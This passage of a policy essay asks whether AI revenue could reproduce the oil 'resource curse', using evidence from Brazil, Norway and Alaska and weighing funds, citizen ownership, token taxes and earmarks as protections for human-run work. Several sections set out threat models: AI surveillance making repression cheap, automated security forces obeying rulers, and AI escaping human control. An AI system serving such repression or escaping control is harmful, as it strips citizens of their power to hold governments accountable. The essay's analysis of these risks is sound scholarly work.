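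Aytaç and colleagues' data on 150 countries from 1973 to 2000 support this theory. Over the long run, energy income reduced political freedom in economies based on patronage but had no detectable effect in economies based on contracts. However, they measure reliance on contracts crudely, by the amount of life insurance people hold, and they count countries with no insurance data as patronage economies.

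Aytaç and colleagues say that a country becomes immune to the resource curse when most of its citizens can find jobs and feed their families in the market. If they are right, AI could remove this protection from established democracies, because an economy in which AI did most of the work would no longer meet that condition, even if the constitution stayed the same. This is an inference from their theory, which they did not apply to AI.

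If the law gave every citizen an equal payment, politicians could not use it to reward or punish particular voters. Protected jobs are different because someone has to decide who gets them. Unless independent bodies did the hiring, reserving jobs for humans could give governments a new way to buy votes.

### Oil money in local elections

Research on Brazil suggests how this could happen. The federal government shares out royalties from offshore oil by a formula based on geography, oil prices and population, so mayors cannot influence how much their municipalities receive. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) covers 939 coastal municipalities over four elections from 2000 to 2012, in which about 30% of incumbent mayors won re-election. A large increase in royalties (one standard deviation) raised a mayor's chance of re-election by about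 6.5 percentage points in places with weak institutions, but made no clear difference where institutions were strong.

Where institutions were weak, the royalties also led to more public employment, more campaign spending and higher turnout. Bhavnani and colleagues think mayors were using public jobs and money to mobilise supporters. Public employees might do well under such a government, but mayors have reason to hire people who can deliver votes, and they may not be the best teachers or nurses.

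Bhavnani and colleagues mainly measured the strength of a municipality's institutions by how much tax it collected relative to the size of its economy. Their result could therefore also be explained by taxpayers watching their mayors more closely. But they found a similar pattern when they measured institutions by average income or by the number of local councils that oversee public services, so taxation may not be the whole explanation.

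Elections alone may not control how politicians use AI tax revenue. The American Interest's *Survival of the Fattest* (2007) argues that accountable institutions can limit patronage. According to Masi and Ricciuti, Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that high resource income slowed growth in democracies without enough checks and balances. For a protected human sector, those checks might include auditors who report unfilled posts and courts that can enforce staffing rules.

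In the United States, a much older democracy, Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe found in 2008 that states more dependent on natural resources had slower economic growth and less competitive politics. Politicians who face less competition are less afraid of losing the next election, and that fear is their main reason to keep an unprofitable promise.

Resource money can also affect how politicians behave. Lagziel, Lehrer and Raveh (2024), in *Resource Windfalls and Political Sabotage*, analysed more than 5 million television advertisements from elections for state governor between 2010 and 2020. They found that resource windfalls led candidates to try harder to damage their opponents, apparently because winning was worth more. *Deep Determinants of Corruption?* used federal corruption convictions from 1976 to 2012 and found that resource extraction made corruption worse only in states where it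 was already high. Even there the effect may be modest. The Journalist's Resource reports an estimate that Tennessee would have had 1.12 more convictions per million people with Louisiana's resource revenue.

Alaska probably comes closest to being an established democracy that does not need its citizens' taxes. Oil has supplied 65 to 90% of the state's revenue, and Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980. The economist Alexander James notes that four of the seven states without an individual income tax are rich in resources. These states remain democracies, but their residents still pay federal taxes, and federal courts and laws help protect their elections. A national government funded by AI revenue would have no higher government to protect its elections.

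The preliminary draft *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?* (Mahdavi, 2019) tests whether oil money made Alaskans less likely to vote. In the 1970s the state paid $100 a month to people aged 65 or over who had lived there for at least 25 years. Because of how officials processed applications, some people happened to receive their first payment shortly before the November 1976 election and others shortly after. Those paid before the election were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote.

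Mahdavi suggests that the money let people do something they preferred to voting, such as going hunting or taking a holiday. If so, the effect on voting might be brief, and people used to a monthly payment might vote as often as anyone else. They would also have a reason to vote if a party threatened to stop the payments. The study covers only 448 registered voters, so it is weak evidence that an AI-funded state would have passive citizens.

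Existing institutions seem to have protected democracies well against collapse, but less well against patronage and weaker competition. A government could break its promise to protected workers and the country would still be considered a democracy.

### Is oil the wrong comparison?

Some readers of *The Intelligence Curse* reject the comparison with oil altogether. One objection is that countries such as Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. That is true, but the Brazilian study avoids this problem by comparing places within one country.

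Another objection is that economic incentives act slowly. If people lose control of their governments, AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying might be more likely causes than a gradual change in who pays the taxes. Those threats may come first, but they are connected to the economic one, because a group that seized power today would still need millions of people to go to work, and full automation would remove that constraint.

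A third objection is that AI able to do every job could also help make weapons or escape human control. If so, governments may never have a long, stable period of living on AI taxes, and the future of human-run schools would be a minor concern.

The comparison with oil has to allow for large differences. Drago and Laine emphasise that AI cannot run out. Oil states have a reason to develop their people's skills because they will one day need another source of income. Saudi Arabia, for example, has tried to build up other industries while reforming its treatment of women. A government with a permanent income from AI would have less reason to develop its people's skills.

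Masi and Ricciuti's explanation of the resource curse points in the opposite direction. They suggest that rulers shut out competitors after discoveries peak because they want to keep control of what is left. If AI revenue kept growing, rulers would have less reason to do this.

Many oil states own their oil, whereas private firms own most leading AI systems. Private ownership could help democracy, because a government that does not control the main source of wealth finds it harder to silence everyone else. Aytaç and colleagues cite the political scientist Steven Fish, who argues that state control of Russia's economy prevented independent political organisations from developing.

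But the owners of AI firms could use their independence to influence the government. *Rent Protection and Political Corruption* (James and Rivera, 2019) models an oil company that gives an official legal and illegal payments in return for lower taxes. The more valuable the oil, the more the company gains from paying. AI firms might have the same reason to lobby for lower taxes, and also for access to protected markets. Private ownership could therefore make dictatorship less likely but human-run sectors harder to protect.

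AI firms would sell more of their products at home than oil companies do. An oil company can export nearly everything it produces, so it loses little if people in its own country become poor. A firm that sells AI tutoring to local families loses customers when those families lose their incomes, and the government loses tax revenue. The firm and the government would both have a reason to make sure that people had money to spend, but not to keep human tutors in work. This reason would weaken if, as Drago and Laine think possible, much of the economy came to consist of companies trading with one another.

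The most worrying difference is that oil pays officials, police and soldiers, but AI could replace them.

### What happens to the threat of revolt?

Some autocrats have shared their oil money because they feared their people, as Oman's ruler did in the 1970s. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this in a world with advanced AI. A ruler would still have no financial reason to invest in people, so only fear would keep him sharing the money. A ruler who had bought off a revolt could go back to repression. And AI would make revolts much easier to detect and defeat.

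Until now, surveillance has needed a lot of people. In its last year, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million, and they still failed to stop the protests of 1989. AI could read messages and follow people's movements with far fewer staff. It could also identify the organisers of a protest before they have persuaded many others to join, when a movement is weakest.

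When repression is cheap, a ruler has less reason to pay for welfare. Suppose a welfare programme that would prevent a revolt costs 10 billion a year, while repression costs 7 billion in pay for police and soldiers. Each year there is also a 5% chance that the police and soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd and the ruler falls, a loss the ruler values at 100 billion. That risk adds an expected 5 billion a year, which brings the cost of repression to 12 billion, so the ruler pays for the welfare programme.

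If AI reduces the cost of the security forces to 2 billion and the chance of refusal to 1%, repression costs 3 billion in total. A ruler who cared only about money and power would then spend less than 3 billion on the programme if people would accept that, and would otherwise stop paying for it. A ruler made rich by AI might still spend the 10 billion to be popular, but citizens could do little if the next ruler decided not to.

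The Iranian revolution shows how strikes and soldiers' refusal to fight can weaken a government, and people could lose both. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off most of the country's oil exports, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared the army neutral. In an AI-run economy, far fewer workers would be able to cut off a government's revenue by striking. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that human security forces can refuse orders, and that a government risks losing their loyalty if it harms the communities they come from too badly. Automated forces would have no such communities, and they would refuse an unlawful order only if someone had designed them to.

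These predictions about technology may prove too pessimistic. A ruler would still depend on the people who controlled the automated forces, and some of them might turn against the government. Citizens could also use AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, and a similar system might detect unfilled teaching posts or a shrinking subsidy long before most voters noticed.

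Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse. But automated policing could weaken democracies. Elections work only if governments leave office when they lose. Today, a leader who refused to go would need many police and soldiers to cooperate. If AI systems did that work, whether the leader left could depend on whose orders they followed.

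## Which fiscal arrangements could make the commitment last?

A fiscal arrangement safeguards human-run sectors only if it would still bind a later government that is short of money or under pressure from AI firms, and so would gain by breaking the commitment to protect them. A government that wants to protect these sectors would need little legal pressure to do it.

Norway and Alaska offer the best evidence. Each has run an oil fund for decades, through changes of governing party and collapses in oil prices, and each made promises about the money that later politicians had reasons to break.

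### Norway's spending rule

Norway found oil in 1969, but its parliament didn't create the oil fund until 1990, and the first deposit came in 1996. By law, all the state's net oil and gas income goes into the fund, whereas Ireland saves only a small part of its corporation tax. The fund invests only abroad. AmCham Norway's *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund returns 5.8% amid AI optimism* reports that it holds shares in almost 9,000 companies. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) puts its value at the end of September 2026 at 22,014 billion kroner, which is about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $410,000 per person in Norway.

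Parliament can legally spend as much of the fund as it likes through the annual budget, but a political guideline limits the spending. Since 2001, governments have committed to withdrawing no more, on average, than the return they expect the fund to earn after inflation. They assumed this would be 4% at first, and lowered it to 3% in 2017. They may withdraw more in a recession and should withdraw less in a boom.

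The fund has earned more than the rate assumed in the guideline. Its return averaged 4.3% a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025, according to *Key figures* from NBIM, the arm of the central bank that manages the fund.

Governments have mostly kept to the guideline. They exceeded it in the early 2000s and again during the pandemic, but later came back below it. For 2027 the government proposes to use 608.4 billion kroner of oil money, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). This is about 2.8% of the fund's value in September. The fund lost 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026. A government that spent oil money as it arrived would have to cut services after a loss like that, but Norway can spread it over many years.

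The guideline even survived the Progress Party's time in government. The party had campaigned for years to use more of the oil money, but after it entered government in 2013, its leader, Siv Jensen, lowered the assumed return from 4% to 3% as finance minister. By then the fund was so large that the change required no painful cuts, so this was only a mild test.

Norway's guideline has no legal force, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for this record. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and its people have kept paying ordinary taxes. If a country copied the guideline without those institutions, any parliamentary majority could drop the commitment.

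The guideline also limits only how much a government spends, not what it buys, so a Norwegian government could close every school without breaking it. A similar fund for AI revenue would give a protected human sector steadier funding, but the sector would still have to compete for its share of the budget each year.

### What Alaska's constitution protects

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) cites Alaska's Permanent Fund as a precedent for turning shared mineral wealth into lasting payments to citizens. In 1976 Alaskans amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund. The amendment allows the state to invest the principal and bars it from spending it, but leaves the use of the fund's income to ordinary law.

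In 1980 the legislature abolished the state income tax and created a yearly dividend for residents. The first payment under the present system, in 1982, was $1,000. State law set later dividends by a formula based on the fund's income over five years, and for more than three decades the state paid what the formula required.

Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the full amount.

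The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the Permanent Fund dividend needs a vote of the legislature every year and that the governor can veto it, regardless of the formula in state law. The state constitution generally forbids legislators to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The court held that a 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund, but not for spending its income.

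| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Money going in | All net oil and gas income, by ordinary law | At least 25% of mineral royalties, by constitution |
| Spending the principal | Parliament may do so | The constitution forbids it |
| Yearly withdrawal | About 3%, by political guideline | 5% of average value, by ordinary law since 2018 |
| Who benefits | Decided in each budget | Decided in each budget, despite the dividend formula |

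The constitutional protection has worked, since no legislature has spent the principal. The dividend has done much worse. It reached $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, but fell to $1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have given each resident well over $3,000. The $1,000 payment was the same as in 1982 but bought only about a third as much.

Voters resisted this. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and back payments. The legislature still didn't restore the formula, because since 2018 the fund has also paid for much of the state's ordinary spending. A bigger dividend now means less money for schools and other services, or new taxes.

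Alaska's experience is discouraging for protected sectors. Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend and would notice a cut, yet the state broke its promise the first time keeping it became very expensive. Few human-run sectors would have as many direct beneficiaries.

Abolishing the income tax made the dividend easier to cut. Cutting it by $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10% of an income of $40,000 but only 1% of an income of $400,000. An income tax could have raised the same money mainly from people who could afford it, but legislators would have had to create one from scratch. A country that abolished its income tax during an AI boom could face the same choice in the first bad year, and funding for its protected sector would be among the easiest to cut.

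Most Alaskans also earn wages, so the dividend is extra money for them. People who had lost their wages to AI would need such a payment to live on. They would fight harder for it than Alaskans did, but they would also have more to fear from the politicians who set it. The main objection to every fund and dividend is that it replaces income earned from many employers with income from the state.

### Could citizens own the AI economy themselves?

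Under universal basic capital, every citizen would own a share of the AI-run economy and receive part of its profits. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare this with taxing capital and paying everyone an equal income. In their model, the two policies can give people the same amount of money. They differ in who owns the capital, and therefore in what the owners would lobby for.

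Suppose AI firms make 100 billion a year in profit. A government could take 40 billion in tax, pay 30 billion to its citizens and keep 10 billion. Alternatively, citizens could own 40% of the firms, receive 40 billion in dividends and pay a quarter of that in tax. Either way, citizens would end up with 30 billion and the government with 10 billion.

A government could take the other 30 billion much more easily under the first arrangement. It could let the payments grow more slowly than the economy, as Alaska let its dividend fall behind the formula. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for this, because slower growth in the payments would allow lower taxes. Under the second arrangement, the government could do so only by raising the tax on every citizen's dividends from 25% to 100% or by confiscating the shares, and the public would notice either one.

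Ownership would also make citizens taxpayers again, at least formally. In Kananga, residents made more demands of their government after collectors registered them as taxpayers, whether or not they paid. Citizens who received a tax bill for their AI dividends might behave similarly, though perhaps not if the company deducted the tax first. But they would have little power to withhold the money. The profits would continue even if no citizen worked, so they could not threaten the government with a strike.

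Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. After Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, for example, many sold them cheaply or handed them to funds that collapsed. But an owner who cannot sell a share, borrow against it or take it abroad depends on whoever runs the scheme, so a ban on sales would restore some of the dependence on the state that ownership was meant to remove.

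A country would also have to acquire the shares. One proposal in the survey would make large firms transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Firms might move abroad to avoid this, so its author suggests basing each contribution on a firm's domestic sales. The deeper problem, according to Korinek and Lockwood, is that investors will expect a government that imposes a one-off levy on existing capital to do it again. Citizens should worry too, since a government able to take shares from firms on their behalf could later take those shares away.

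Widespread ownership of AI firms could help or harm human-run sectors. People with a secure income could pay for human teachers and carers themselves, whatever the government did. But as shareholders, they would profit from opening protected markets to AI. In the earlier tutoring example, the ban cost AI firms 160 million in profits. If ten million citizens owned 40% of those firms, lifting the ban would bring each of them 6.40 a year before tax, which is too little to turn many parents against human tutors. Lifting a ban on AI in engineering or software could be worth far more to them, so widespread ownership might turn voters against the most expensive bans.

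### Public funds that hold AI shares

A state can also own the shares through a fund and spend the income. Korinek and Lockwood favour starting early, because such a fund works as insurance. If AI progress stalls, the fund earns a modest return and the state still collects wage taxes. If AI replaces most workers, wage tax revenue shrinks but the shares should rise in value.

Syed and colleagues propose building the fund without confiscation. Firms that accept large public research grants, computing power or government contracts would hand over 1 to 5% of their equity. A levy on automation would provide more money, and the fund's income would go to citizens' dividends, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services. The proposal does not fix how the income is divided among these uses, so a government could still favour one over another.

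A successful fund would give the government an income that doesn't depend on taxpayers. That income would be steadier than oil revenue and easier to collect than tax from companies that can move abroad. It would help a government that wants to protect human work, but the drawback is that a government that doesn't would have one less reason to care whether people have jobs.

A fund that owned AI firms at home would also give the government a second reason to end the exclusions that protect human-run sectors, because the government would collect both tax and dividends on the extra profits. Investing only abroad, as Norway does, would largely avoid this problem. A country with 1% of the world's AI customers would gain very little as a shareholder from opening its own schools to AI. Such funds therefore best suit countries that import their AI, which are also most at risk from losing wage taxes.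 The United States could not invest only abroad and still own much of the AI industry, because so many leading firms are American.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* compares saving AI revenue in a public fund with paying it out. Paying it out produces the least inequality but builds no public savings. Saving it strengthens the public finances and returns ownership of the economy from foreign investors to the country, but helps people less in the near term. The paper presents the choice between them as a political one that the simulation cannot settle.

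The model also leaves out most of the politics that would decide whether either policy lasted. It assumes that a government can impose and collect its taxes. The paper discusses lobbying, threats to leave and foreign retaliation, but does not model them as political strategies. The model also has no measure of welfare, so it cannot show that one policy is better for people overall. Its results are useful for comparing taxes, but they are not evidence that a later government would leave the fund alone.

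An endowment would give politicians less control over the money than an annual subsidy does. The state could give a fund to an independent trust, which would spend 3% of it each year on human-run schools or care homes. In the earlier worked example, the subsidy after 20 years was 9.8 units, so an endowment to replace it would need to be about 325 units, or 72% of that year's national output. Norway's fund is worth several times the country's annual output, so saving this much is possible, but few countries could do it. A government could also seize the endowment, as Henry VIII did when he took the English monasteries' land in the 1530s.

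### Taxing AI before governments lose interest

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before those governments lose the incentive to look after their people. If an AI company charged $1 for some tokens and the rate was 10%, it would owe 10 cents in tax. The company that supplied the computing power would check the number of tokens against its own logs. If that check failed, officials would charge a standard amount for that kind of model, an idea borrowed from how Norway taxes oil companies. Inspectors would look inside the model only as a last resort.

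The tax would apply where people use AI, so a country without AI companies could collect it. But it would cover only sales to final consumers, so a family would pay it on an AI tutor, while an AI-run bakery would pay nothing on its AI. Companies could also avoid the tax by running AI models on their own machines, a problem Irwin and colleagues acknowledge they have not solved.

To avoid discouraging innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach transformative levels. A government could then pass the law early and collect nothing for years. During that time, nobody would depend on the money, and AI firms would have a strong reason to seek repeal before they owed anything. A small tax that began at once would be a better commitment, because it would create a working tax office and a group of people who expected the revenue.

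*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* offers some support for acting early. It finds that the later a government introduces a wealth tax, the more unequal the country ends up, and that each further delay does more harm than the last. But this finding is about inequality, not whether an early tax would survive.

The survey and the simulation both cast doubt on whether a token tax is the right tool, though for opposite reasons. Growiec and colleagues assume that software can run on any suitable machine and that hardware limits growth. Under these assumptions, once AI can do every essential task, nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. The share earned by AI software shrinks towards zero, which would leave a token tax with almost nothing to tax.

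The simulation instead predicts that the lasting profit will go to the owners of leading AI models, and this is its argument for a levy on AI revenue. Tokens are a poor measure of that revenue, partly because AI companies decide how to count them. Irwin and colleagues' percentage rate would reduce this problem but not the others.

This disagreement matters for any long-term promise. If a law paid for human teachers out of a tax on AI software and the profits moved to hardware, the teachers would lose their funding without any politician breaking a promise. A safer law would guarantee a sum and let governments change the tax that paid for it.

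Growiec and colleagues also describe a plan to cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to avoid because they would pay before building anything. But a government that relied on permit sales could raise more money by issuing more permits, so it would have a reason to loosen the cap.

Foreign governments can also pressure a country into breaking its commitment. According to the simulation's discussion of digital services taxes, Canada repealed its tax and India dropped a similar levy under American pressure. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of countries would be harder to bully. The coalition might also bind its members, since a government that wanted to favour AI firms would have to leave it openly.

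### Earmarking the money

Several American proposals would reserve AI revenue for workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes one that would create a fund to retrain them, and another that would impose a 10% surcharge on tokens and put the revenue in a "lockbox" for people who lose their jobs. A government could earmark money for human-run sectors in the same way.

Earmarks are easy to undermine. If a government already spends 10 billion on human-run schools and then earmarks 10 billion of AI tax for them, it can withdraw the original 10 billion and leave the schools no better off. It can also spend the earmarked money on other things. Britain set up a Road Fund in 1920 to spend motor taxes on roads. Winston Churchill, as chancellor, began diverting money from it in 1926, and motor taxes stopped being reserved for roads in 1937.

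US Social Security has lasted much longer. Franklin Roosevelt insisted on funding it with workers' own payroll contributions, so that "no damn politician" could scrap it. Each worker builds up a record of contributions and expects a pension in return, whereas the motorists who paid into the Road Fund had no personal claim on it. The protection is political, since Congress can change the benefits, but it has held for about 90 years. An earmarked AI tax would lack this advantage because the companies would pay it and other people would benefit.

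A fixed percentage can also end up giving the human sector far more than it needs. At the start of the earlier example, the subsidy for human work cost 44% of the tax from the AI-run economy. If the law had reserved that percentage permanently, the human sector would have received 53.8 units after 20 years, more than the value of everything it produced. A finance minister would have a good argument for taking back the excess, and might take more than that. An earmark that covered the sector's actual costs would give politicians less of an excuse to cut it.

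### Making people cheaper to hire

Governments could also tax work less. In OECD countries, taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone, according to the simulation paper. Suppose a worker costs an employer $60,000, including $20,000 in tax, and an AI system that can do the job costs $50,000. If the government abolished the tax and the worker's take-home pay stayed the same, the worker would cost $40,000 and keep the job. But if the AI system's cost later fell to $5,000, the worker would still cost more, even without the tax.

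Syed and colleagues would pay for lower payroll taxes with a levy on automation. The cut in the payroll tax rate would be:

cut in rate = κ × levy revenue / taxable wages

Here κ is the share of the levy reserved for this purpose. With κ at one half, the rate falls by 5 percentage points if the levy raises 30 billion and wages total 300 billion. If the levy later raises 90 billion and wages have shrunk to 150 billion, the cut grows to 30 points. The help therefore grows automatically as AI spreads, and removing it would visibly raise taxes on workers and their employers.

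The levy itself would be harder to run. Each firm's rate would depend partly on whether its AI replaced workers or helped them, so officials would have to divide the value of a finished job between the person and the machine. Firms would dispute those decisions, and a government that wanted to favour AI could rule in their favour without changing the law.

A larger problem is that cutting taxes on work, while it encourages employers to hire people, weakens the government's own financial reason to want people working. With a cut of 30 percentage points, the government might collect no payroll tax, and nearly all the replacement revenue would come from automation. The policy makes most sense as temporary help for workers who cost only slightly more than the AI that could replace them.

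### A promise that someone can enforce

Alaska's fund suggests that constitutional protection can work, but only for what the constitution specifies. California's constitution protects funding for something closer to a human-run sector. Proposition 98, which voters approved in 1988, guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount of money each year, usually around 40% of the state's general budget. It does not cover California State University, whose lecturers the 2026 staffing law protects.

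Legislators can suspend the guarantee for a year with a two-thirds vote, and did so for 2004–05, 2010–11 and 2023–24. After a suspension, they must return funding to its earlier path as the state's revenue recovers. The guarantee therefore makes a quiet, permanent cut to school budgets much harder, though a government can still cut them in a crisis. Alaska's dividend had no comparable rule for restoring it.

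Proposition 98 guarantees money for schools but not teachers, so schools could spend more and more of it on AI. The staffing law requires a human lecturer but does not set how many. A stronger guarantee would combine funding with a staffing requirement, for example by capping the number of pupils per human teacher and requiring the state to pay for the teachers needed. It could also let parents go to court when teaching posts were left vacant. Many more people would then have a personal claim to defend, and it would concern a service they used rather than somebody else's job.

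If AI teaching became much better than human teaching, a constitutional requirement to hire human teachers would leave children with the worse kind until enough politicians or voters agreed to change the constitution. A court order to hire teachers would also work only while the government still obeyed its courts.
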